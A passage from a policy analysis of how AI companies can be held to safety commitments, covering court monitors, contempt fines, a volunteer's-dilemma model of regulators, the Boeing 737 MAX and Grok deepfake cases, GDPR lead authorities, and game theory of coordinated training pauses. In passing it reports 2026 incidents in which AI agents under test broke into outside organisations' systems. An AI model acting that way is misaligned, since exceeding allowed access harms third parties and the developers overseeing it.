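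A monitor is an outsider who checks whether the company is obeying and reports to the court or the agency. Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement created a committee of three software experts, paid by Microsoft, who could read its source code, interview its staff and use offices on its campus. One weakness was that nobody could use the committee's findings as evidence in court. When Microsoft was slow to produce technical documents that the settlement required, the judge extended parts of the settlement beyond their planned end in 2007, and the last parts expired in 2011. The embedded evaluators at AI developers resemble this committee, but they have no court to enforce compliance.

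If a company disobeys, the judge can hold it in contempt. Federal judges can set daily fines that grow until the company gives in. California's state courts, where Bonta sued, have less to work with. The ordinary fine for contempt is at most $1,000, and the Unfair Competition Law adds up to $6,000 for each deliberate violation of an injunction, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A developer that ignored one term for four weeks would owe

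28 × $6,000 = $168,000,

while the four-week lead in the earlier example was worth $77 million. A judge can also jail a person who is able to obey and refuses, which executives would take more seriously. Still, the state should ask for larger agreed penalties in any settlement.

### How Facebook's order failed

The FTC's order against Facebook shows that a company can pass outside assessments while breaking its promises. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private, then letting others see it. Facebook settled, and the final order, issued in August 2012, banned misleading statements about privacy and required a comprehensive privacy programme, with outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

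According to the FTC, Facebook was misleading its users again four months after the order became final. It removed the notice on its main privacy page that apps used by a person's friends could also collect that person's information, but it kept sharing the information.

The assessments didn't reveal this. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC for them, and PwC had produced three reports by 2017. In the third, which covered February 2015 to February 2017, PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. The FTC began its investigation only after newspapers exposed the full story in March 2018.

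The failure had several causes, and most of them would apply to an AI developer. Facebook chose and paid its assessor, which could rely heavily on what managers told it. The assessor checked whether a programme existed and seemed to work, which is easier than checking whether users were being misled. The reports were also two years apart. A leading AI developer might release several models in that time, and the Hugging Face attack lasted less than three days.

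The order did make the second case much more expensive. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking it, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year. The FTC could not normally have obtained a penalty for a first offence. Under the settlement's stricter terms, the agency would approve the assessor, the assessor could no longer rely mainly on managers' word, and Mark Zuckerberg would have to certify compliance personally. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left unchanged the business model that had caused the violations.

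Those terms seem to have improved the detection of violations more than they improved compliance. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order as well. This time it could cite gaps that the independent assessor had found. The FTC proposed to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied. Meta denied the accusations and challenged the agency in court.

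That proposal is the part most worth borrowing. Under the 2012 order, Facebook could keep launching products while an assessor prepared a report on its past conduct. If a decree against OpenAI required a court-approved monitor to confirm that a test environment was sealed before the next large training run, a delay in checking would hold up the run. OpenAI would then have a strong reason to hand over its records promptly, which Bonta says it hasn't done so far. The monitor would need enough staff to answer within days, and the judge would need a quick way to overrule a mistaken refusal.

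## What goes wrong when several authorities can act on the same incident?

When several authorities can act on the same AI incident, each may leave the work to another or see only part of the evidence. Their orders may conflict. The company may arrange its business to answer to the most lenient authority, and its home government may protect it from the rest. These failures call for different remedies. For example, adding authorities makes each more likely to wait for another to act, but it makes it harder for one government to protect a company.

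### Waiting for somebody else

The volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, models how people can each wait for someone else to act. Suppose that N identical authorities learn of the same incident and decide at the same moment, without communicating, whether to act. Only one needs to act. If any of them does, every authority gains b, but each one that acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each authority would rather act than have nobody act, but would most like another to do it.

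Let q be the chance that any one authority stays out. An authority that acts gets b − c for certain. An authority that stays out gets b unless the other N − 1 all stay out too, so on average it gets b × (1 − q^(N−1)). If acting paid better, everyone would act, and each would then do better by staying out. If staying out paid better, nobody would act, and each would then do better by acting. The two must therefore be equal:

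b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1)), so q^(N−1) = c/b.

The chance that all N stay out is q^N, which equals

(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table sets the cost at 30% of the benefit, and then doubles it.

| Number of authorities | Chance that a given authority acts (c/b = 0.3) | Chance that nobody acts (c/b = 0.3) | Chance that nobody acts (c/b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% | 36% |
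| 5 | 26% | 22% | 53% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% | 57% |

An authority always acts if it knows it is the only one that can. When ten authorities can act, each is so likely to rely on the others that more than a quarter of incidents get no response.

Most of these assumptions don't hold for real regulators. They can watch one another and act later, and joining an action is usually easier than starting one. A victim's government also has more to gain from acting than other governments do, so everyone may expect it to go first, and the dilemma disappears if it does.

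One authority's action may not protect people in other countries. If Indonesia blocks a chatbot, people in Canada are no safer, so Canada can't rely on Indonesia's block. Suppose an authority gets an extra benefit, a, only if it acts itself. The formula then uses c − a in place of c. If a is 20% of b, the ratio of this term to b falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the chance that none of ten authorities acts falls from 26% to 8%.

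Authorities can also wait because of procedure. For example, Australia's federal police didn't investigate the Medicare breach, which nobody formally reported to them as a crime.

### Partial evidence, conflicting orders and mild jurisdictions

After the AI agent incidents of 2026, Australia had OpenAI's account of a breach in its own systems, California had a count of more than 80 incidents but no details, and the European Commission had answers to its questionnaires. Few countries have a routine way to combine this kind of partial information. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border information sharing was among the clearest gaps. Their method would miss confidential contacts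 between agencies, so the real situation may be somewhat better.

Conflicting orders are probably rarer than they seem. If one authority requires ten safeguards and another requires six of the same ten, the company can satisfy both by adopting all ten. Orders conflict when one authority demands what another forbids. In May 2025, for example, an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, while European law gives people a right to have their data erased, with some exceptions for legal claims. Agent incidents could cause a similar conflict. State attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face attack, but an agent's logs might contain personal data that another country's regulator wants destroyed.

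Researchers disagree about how easily an AI company can take advantage of lenient rules. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a developer could keep the same trained model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving Europeans full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum at little extra cost. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost more than following the Code worldwide.

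Which argument is right depends on the rule. A developer can easily confine a ban on certain outputs to one country, but it can't carry out one training run differently for each country. It could, however, move the run to a country with milder rules, which would be easy to find. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they identified were in binding law, and that none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated.

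### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation normally relies on a lead authority. The regulator in the manufacturer's home country certifies a new aircraft, and other countries mostly accept its judgement after limited checks of their own. For the Boeing 737 MAX, that regulator was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work.

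A MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The groundings came over the next three days:

- On 11 March, China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft. The FAA told other regulators that it was still airworthy.
- On 12 March, Singapore, Australia, Britain and then the EU's aviation safety agency stopped it from flying. The FAA said it had no basis for doing the same.
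- On 13 March, Canada grounded it, citing satellite data that suggested similarities between the two flights. The United States followed within hours.

The FAA said it had acted on new evidence from the crash site and satellite data. That may be true, but by then almost every other large market had closed to the aircraft. The FAA had also held important evidence of its own for months. In December 2018, an internal analysis estimated that the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed its software. A congressional committee made this estimate public only a year later, so the regulators that acted first did so without it.

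Each regulator had to protect its own airspace, anyone could see which countries had not acted, and each grounding made the next easier to justify. The situation therefore had little in common with the volunteer's dilemma.

The restriction also lasted 20 months in the US, until the FAA allowed flights again in November 2020. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one, and pilots had to train in simulators. To get its whole market back, Boeing also had to satisfy other regulators. The EU's agency ran its own test flights and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023.

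### The dispute over Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) and available on his social network, X. On 23 and 24 December 2025, X introduced a button that let people edit other users' photos with Grok. Within days, users were making sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Users had asked for the images, but the companies say their policies prohibited such images.

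X first restricted the feature on 8 January, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. By then, French ministers had gone to prosecutors and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had contacted X. Governments took formal steps over the next three weeks.

| Authority | First formal step in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok, 10 January | Restored access on 1 February, with conditions |
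| Malaysia | Blocked Grok, 11 January | Restored access on 23 January |
| Britain (Ofcom) | Opened an investigation of X, 12 January | No decision by mid-October |
| California | Opened an investigation of xAI, 14 January | Demanded in January that xAI stop |
| Philippines | Announced a block, 15 January | Lifted it on 21 January |
| Canada (privacy commissioner) | Opened an investigation, 15 January | Found in June that both companies had broken the law |
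| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X, 26 January | Still open in early December |

On 14 January X said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to AFP's *Pressure piles on Musk's X to curb sexualised deepfakes* (2026). For image creation more generally, it promised a block only in places where such images are illegal. Malaysia's regulators found the changes incomplete and kept their block for another nine days. Indonesia lifted its block after X promised to obey the country's laws, as AFP's *Grok faces global backlash over AI tool enabling sexualised deepfake images* (2026) reports. (ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) puts this a week earlier, but AFP cites an Indonesian official who announced it on 1 February.)

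The number of images seems to have fallen quickly. The research group AI Forensics found that more than half of the Grok images it sampled in late December showed people in minimal clothing, compared with about 10% on 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall came before the Canadian and EU investigations began. The most likely causes are X's first restriction, the two earliest blocks and public anger, but nobody can separate their effects.

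Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June the Canadian commissioner concluded that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. The same week, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the service.

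Some of the weaker authorities obtained useful changes. Canada's privacy commissioner can't issue orders, and the companies rejected his conclusions, but they agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits until the problem is resolved, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) says it had no power to investigate the making of illegal images on the separate Grok app, yet xAI restricted the app after talks with the regulator. The company may have wanted to avoid a new law or another block, and it may also have wanted to fix the problem.

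### What made the pressure add up

In both cases, outsiders could see the harm without asking the company. Regulators learned of the crashes from the news, and researchers could count Grok's images on X. Several authorities could also act without the company's help, by closing their airspace or blocking a website. Their demands were similar enough that one fix could satisfy many of them.

The pressure on Boeing had a wider effect than the pressure on xAI because the MAX had one basic design. Boeing couldn't sell the aircraft with safe software in Europe and the old software elsewhere without an obvious scandal. xAI was able to vary its restrictions by country. Ofcom reports that the company's later limits on pornographic images apply to people with UK internet addresses, so they don't apply elsewhere.

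The incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had fewer of these advantages. The evidence was in private logs, and no foreign government could stop a test in San Francisco by blocking a website. But if one authority got a developer to seal its test environments, the repair would protect potential victims in every country, as Boeing's did.

### American objections to European enforcement

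A foreign authority that acts against an American company may also face opposition from the US government. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio criticised the fine, and Social Media Today's *EU Launches New Investigation Into X Over Grok-Generated Images* quotes a description of it as "an attack on all American tech platforms". Later that month, the State Department imposed visa bans on a former EU commissioner and four campaigners, including the head of the group that soon afterwards produced the estimate of 3 million Grok images. In January, when Britain's prime minister raised the possibility of banning X, a member of Congress called for sanctions against Britain.

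The American position has serious arguments behind it. EU rules for the largest platforms and models apply mostly to American companies, and American voters have no say in those rules. A European rule about training could also change the model that Americans use. But the Digital Services Act applies to companies from any country, and the Commission has brought cases against the Chinese-owned platforms TikTok and AliExpress. Companies can also choose not to sell in Europe.

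The objection is weak in the Grok case because people in Europe used Grok and appeared in its images. Canada's commissioner claimed jurisdiction on similar grounds, noting that X had about 8.8 million daily users there and earned money from them. The objection is stronger against the Commission's possible cases over internal tests, at least until the Commission finds a European victim. A government can answer the objection well if an agent has entered its own computers, as happened to Australia's.

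Threats of retaliation give authorities more to lose by acting. If they doubled this loss, c in Diekmann's model, from 30% to 60% of the benefit, the chance that none of ten authorities acts would rise from 26% to 57%. Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension with the United States, and that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

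So far the pressure has not stopped European enforcement. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). In December it accused Meta of failing to control scam advertisements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. The accusation is preliminary but could lead to a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover.

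The Grok case is a harder test because it concerns content that is clearly illegal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X never mentioned Grok as a risk in its three annual risk reports. She argues that if the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences here, it will struggle with more contested subjects such as disinformation. She is right about the stakes, but the delay doesn't yet show that American pressure is working, since the Commission has spent less than a year on Grok and needed more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings against Meta.

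### The case for overlap

The strongest reason to keep several enforcers is that one of them may not want to act. Suppose each authority has a 30% chance of being unwilling, perhaps because it has grown too close to the company. The chance that three independent authorities are all unwilling is only 2.7% (0.3³). But if the same government can threaten all three with tariffs, they are not independent, and the chance will be much closer to 30%.

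At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. No other EU regulator had gone that far. Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so no other country's regulator was in charge.

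When several authorities investigate the same incident, a company may have to answer the same questions many times. The Grok images led to a Commission investigation and an inquiry by Ireland's data protection regulator, and French prosecutors added sexual deepfakes to an investigation of X that they had begun over other matters. Companies can reasonably ask authorities to share their questions and take one another's penalties into account, but it would be less reasonable to ask that only one authority be allowed to act.

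### Choosing a lead authority

Naming a lead authority solves the volunteer's dilemma by establishing in advance who has to act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, uses this system for companies that operate in several member states. The regulator in the country where the company has its main European base runs the case. It sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, a board of all the national regulators settles the dispute by vote.

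The system gives companies one main regulator and one decision that applies throughout the EU, but it can be very slow. Campaigners complained about the legal basis for Facebook's and Instagram's advertising on the day the law took effect. The regulator in Ireland, where Meta has its European base, didn't issue final decisions until the turn of 2023, more than four and a half years later.

Critics also suspect capture, meaning that a regulator has come to favour the companies it oversees. Ireland depends heavily on taxes from American technology companies, and its regulator sometimes proposed mild penalties. It proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but the fine was €225 million after the board intervened. It proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the board's decision led to a fine of €1.2 billion. These examples show why other regulators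 need the power to overrule a lead authority, but they don't prove capture. Regulators can honestly disagree about penalties, and Ireland has since imposed very large fines on TikTok and LinkedIn.

Companies can also partly choose which authority leads. OpenAI made its Dublin subsidiary responsible for its European users' data in February 2024, and Italy's regulator later passed its ongoing concerns to Ireland's. There are ordinary reasons to put an office in Dublin, but after the move Italy's regulator could act alone only in urgent cases.

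The AI Act gives the Commission sole power over general-purpose models, rather than relying on a lead authority in the company's host country. But this means the US government needs to pressure only one body, and no member state can take over if the Commission hesitates. A lead authority would work better with a deadline, after which another authority could take the case. The EU has moved in this direction for data protection, with a regulation adopted in late 2025 that sets time limits of roughly 12 to 15 months for cross-border cases from 2027.

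### Sharing evidence and recognising orders

In a joint investigation, several authorities examine the same evidence, but each still makes its own decision. After the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded, the FAA invited experts from nine other aviation authorities, including those of China and the EU, to review how it had certified the aircraft. After about six months, they reported that the FAA had known too little about the software involved in the crashes to assess Boeing's work independently. The FAA might not have said this so bluntly if it had done the review alone. A similar group for AI agents could examine one set of logs from OpenAI, so that each government wouldn't have to request its own.

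Sharing evidence without a joint investigation is cheaper and quicker, but it can discourage companies from reporting. In the earlier example, a developer faced a full sanction of 100 with a 20% chance of detection, so it would report a breach if that reduced the sanction to 19. If the authority passes the report to a second country that also has a sanction of 100 but offers no leniency, reporting costs the developer 119, while staying silent costs it 40 on average. Countries that share reports should therefore agree to honour each other's leniency, or at least not to base a fine on a shared report.

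Under mutual recognition, one country's order takes effect in the others without a new case. This works better for restrictions than for clearances, because a wrongly copied clearance may return a dangerous model to service, while a wrongly copied restriction only limits a model's use for a while. The Boeing 737 MAX's original certification was a clearance that other countries largely copied. Mutual recognition of restrictions still needs an exception, because some governments would use it to silence a chatbot that criticised them.

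### A restriction that starts by default

Authorities could also agree beforehand on a restriction that starts automatically after a certain kind of incident and stays in force until they decide otherwise. For example, if an agent enters an outside organisation's systems during training, the developer might have to stop training similar agents with live internet access. No authority then has to volunteer to act, and the public stays protected even if the authorities are slow to decide.

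Under the GDPR, a regulator that isn't in charge of a case can still impose its own measures in its own country for up to three months if the matter is urgent. Norway, which applies the GDPR without belonging to the EU, used this power against Meta in the summer of 2023. It banned advertising based on tracking users' behaviour without their consent, then fined the company 1 million kroner for each day it carried on. This forced a decision on a dispute that was by then more than five years old. In late October the board of regulators extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area, and Ireland adopted it two weeks later.

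False alarms are the main risk. If any of ten authorities can trigger a restriction, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 40%. A restriction that only one authority triggers should therefore be narrow and should expire after a few weeks unless a second authority confirms it.

The rule would also need American support, because the companies in the 2026 agent incidents train their models mainly in the United States. Without that support, other governments could apply the default only to sales and use in their own countries.

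## Can rival companies or states hold one another to an agreed restriction?

Rivals can hold one another to an agreed restriction if they are likely to notice a breach and can make the violator lose more than it gained. Some arms control and environmental treaties have met both conditions. The AI agreements that companies and governments reached in 2026 do not, mainly because neither the White House accord nor the US-China dialogue sets a penalty for a breach.

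### Why a rival may break a shared pause

Suppose two developers agree to pause the training of their most capable models. Both would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do best by training in secret while the other waits. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the developers faced this choice only once, both would break the agreement, but when they face it repeatedly, each has a reason to comply because the other may respond to a breach by resuming training.

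Let R be what each developer gets per period when both keep the pause, T what a developer gets by breaking it undetected, and P what each gets when they race. The discount factor δ works as it did for delayed fines, but per period instead of per year. The developers support the pause with a threat that both will race forever once either detects a breach.

Breaking the pause gains T − R immediately. The rival detects the breach with probability q, and from the next period the offender gets P instead of R every time. The developer therefore keeps the pause when

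T − R ≤ δ × q × (R − P) / (1 − δ),

which is the same as

δ ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + q(R − P)).

In the table, R is 3 and P is 1. The last column shows what happens if the secret trainer expects a much bigger prize.

| Chance of detection per period | Discount factor needed if T = 5 | Discount factor needed if T = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
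| 10% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The discount factor depends on how patient a developer is and how likely the contest is to continue. A developer that discounts the future at 10% a year, and sees a 20% chance each year that somebody will pull far enough ahead to end the contest, has a discount factor of about 0.73. If T is 5, it would keep to the pause only if the annual chance of detection were at least 37.5%.

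The model assumes equal rivals, no false alarms and no known final period. If both developers knew when the contest would end, they would break the pause in the last period. They would then have no reason to keep it in the period before, and so on back to the start.

How much the parties believe they could win matters as much as the chance of detection. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". A developer or government that believes this has a very high T. In the table, raising T from 5 to 11 does as much damage to the agreement as cutting the chance of detection from 100% to 25%.

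### Why resuming the race is a poor punishment

If racing is disastrous, so that P in the formula is −5 instead of 1, the discount factor needed when detection is certain falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A more dangerous race therefore seems to make the pause easier to keep, but only if each side believes that the other would really start one.

A developer that responds to a breach by racing increases a danger it also faces. If two racing developers are likely to cause a catastrophe, the one that kept to the agreement may be better off staying behind, and its rival can predict this before cheating. Even if racing is the best response to a rival that keeps cheating, both would gain by restoring the pause soon afterwards, so a developer that expects to be back in the agreement within a month has little reason to fear a threat to race forever.

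A permanent race is also a bad response to a mistake. A rival might have counted OpenAI's slow response to its September alert as a breach, but abandoning a shared pause over it would have been foolish.

In the Iran nuclear agreement, one party's only remedy was to resume the activity it had agreed to restrict. The 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. When the United States left in 2018, Iran could not impose a comparable penalty on it. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits step by step, but this did not bring the US back and made Iran's own position more dangerous.

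The other side had a better remedy, because United Nations sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. No permanent member could therefore use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China disputed their validity.

### Penalties that fall on the party at fault

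Suppose that a developer caught breaking the pause pays a penalty, F, in the next period, and the pause then continues. The penalty deters a breach if

δ × q × F ≥ T − R.

With T at 5, a discount factor of 0.8 and a 25% chance of detection, F must be at least 10. This minimum equals what the offender would lose in a permanent race, but the honest developer no longer has to lose as well.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the lasting ones usually had graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught people breaking the rules of the common land could demand sake from them. A small penalty showed the offender that somebody had noticed and reassured everyone else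 that they were not the only ones obeying.

AI developers could copy this by answering a first minor breach with extra inspections, and a repeated one with a delay to the offender's next release. But Ostrom's villagers could easily watch one another, and taking extra grass did not give a villager a lasting advantage over the others. One secret training run might give a developer a lasting lead, so a serious breach would need a heavy penalty the first time.

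The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned members from trading in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. If a member fell behind, the others could offer help, then issue a warning, and finally suspend some of its rights under the treaty. When Russia missed its deadline in the 1990s, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close the factories that made them. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000.

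That combination worked partly because industry was developing substitutes, so there was little to gain from cheating. A developer asked to delay a more capable model has no comparable substitute to sell.

Cutting off an offender's access to advanced chips would be a better-targeted penalty than racing against it, because it would hurt the offender far more than the countries imposing the penalty. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands control most of the supply chain. The penalty could work well against an American or European developer. It is harder to use against China, because the US already restricts sales of advanced chips there and can't threaten to withhold chips it doesn't supply.

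The US could instead relax its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in return for verified restraint, and tighten them again after a breach. Amodei, however, supports these controls so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the US and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Keeping them may well protect the American lead, but it leaves China with less to lose by breaking an agreement.

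A column in The New Indian Express bases a related criticism on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the column, the model suggests that greater fear of a catastrophe, rather than a shortage of chips, will make the laggard stop. That is a good reason to share evidence about dangerous incidents with China. It is less relevant to withholding chips as a penalty, because a general shortage affects the laggard whether or not it keeps its promises.

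### What rivals can see

Penalties work only if someone notices the breach. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries had trouble detecting them. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the US and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which they could count by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

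Amodei has proposed four levels of cooperation with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and he offers SALT as the model. The New Indian Express objects that a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

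The objection is right that nobody can measure the speed of improvement from a satellite. A treaty could instead limit things that are easier to measure, such as the number of chips in a data centre or its electricity use. Amodei admits that companies may be able to get round such limits, for example by getting more out of each chip. Inspectors inside the companies could check how the chips were being used, but China would have to let them into its laboratories.

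Even measurable breaches can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol had banned, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. After the Chinese authorities acted, emissions fell. Almost every country belonged to the treaty, and a global network of stations monitored the air, yet the discovery took more than five years. AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

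### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a pause triggered by a test result rather than a set date. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and tells the others, which pause related work too. The developers then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

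A developer has less to lose by honestly reporting a dangerous result if its rivals will pause too. OpenAI had no such assurance when it paused in August and September 2026. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to set up a scheme for coordinated pauses, which differ mainly in what a developer risks by refusing to pause.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | What it risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
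| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Bad publicity |
| Agreement among developers | A contract | An agreed penalty or damages, if a court will enforce the contract |
| Shared auditor | The terms on which all the developers hire the same auditor | Losing the auditor's approval |
| Legal requirement | A statute | A penalty or court order |

As with a duty to report, a developer can avoid a pause by not looking hard for problems. The scheme makes this more tempting in one respect, because a bad result also stops the developer's rivals, who may resent it. The simplest solution would be to have a shared auditor choose the tests. The auditor would also have to decide what counts as "related" work, since a rival will say that its own training run has nothing to do with the problem.

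### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for the industry to improve its models more slowly, without halting training. The plan begins with evaluators embedded at each company, so that any later commitment can be verified. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

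The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's "Dario is right" accepted the full plan. Altman committed OpenAI only to the evaluators, and Musk committed to no policy.

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei as saying that regulation is the most effective method because it reaches companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A statute would change the game described above because a developer could keep to the limit without trusting its rivals to punish one another.

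Amodei goes further in this direction in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

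In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports much of this but doubts that the reports, tests and audits are strong enough. He fears that an unwilling company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's SB 53 and another for its own decisions. A legislature could address part of this objection by letting the evaluator's findings block a training run or release until the company fixes the problem. A speed limit would still have to be defined precisely enough to make a breach clear.

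### Should rivals test one another's models?

Musk proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. Rivals have the necessary skill and, unlike an evaluator that the developer pays, a strong reason to find faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate faults to delay a competing product. Two companies might instead learn to be lenient with each other, because each fears what the other could report next time. An independent referee with access to both sets of results would reduce these risks.

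OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a narrower agreement. According to Fladgate, it would be legally binding, and each company would look for weaknesses in the other's commercially available models and guarantee not to keep the other's data. Because these models are already on sale, the tests would come too late to inform the release decisions that Musk had in mind. They would also miss the kind of misbehaviour that happened during companies' internal training and testing in 2026.

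The agreement would give each company a legal remedy if the other refused access or kept its data. But the terms Fladgate reports don't cover what a company must do when its model fails. The two companies tested each other's public models once before, in 2025, and published what they found. That made each company's weaknesses easier to see, but each company still decided for itself whether to fix them.

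### The antitrust obstacle

A shared slowdown could be illegal in the United States. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises serious problems under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. An existing law partly protects some joint research, but it suits companies that want to do research together better than those that want to agree to do less of it.

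A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rival companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe structures. Antitrust officials also have reason to distrust agreements about the pace of a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

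Antitrust law also weakens the penalties that would keep an agreement in force. A court won't enforce an illegal contract, so a developer that kept the pause might not be able to sue one that broke it. The other developers also couldn't safely punish the offender by jointly refusing to deal with it. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dressmakers that had boycotted shops selling copies of their designs, even though they said they were fighting piracy.

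Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared they wanted to keep out new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

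Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, replied that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver to discuss it. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law leaves room for such talks, citing an official statement that allows companies to share cybersecurity information. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under the protection of a waiver.

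Lehane and Amodei are at least partly talking about different things. Companies can warn one another about a faulty test environment without agreeing to release their models later. An agreement to slow down carries much more legal risk. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging".

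The formula gives some support to Ferguson's suspicion. Anything that makes mutual restraint more profitable raises R, so an agreement that lets established companies charge more and keep out newcomers will be easier to maintain than one that only makes AI safer. An exemption should therefore cover specific safety measures, exclude agreements on prices or customers, let new companies join on equal terms, and expire unless the government renews it.

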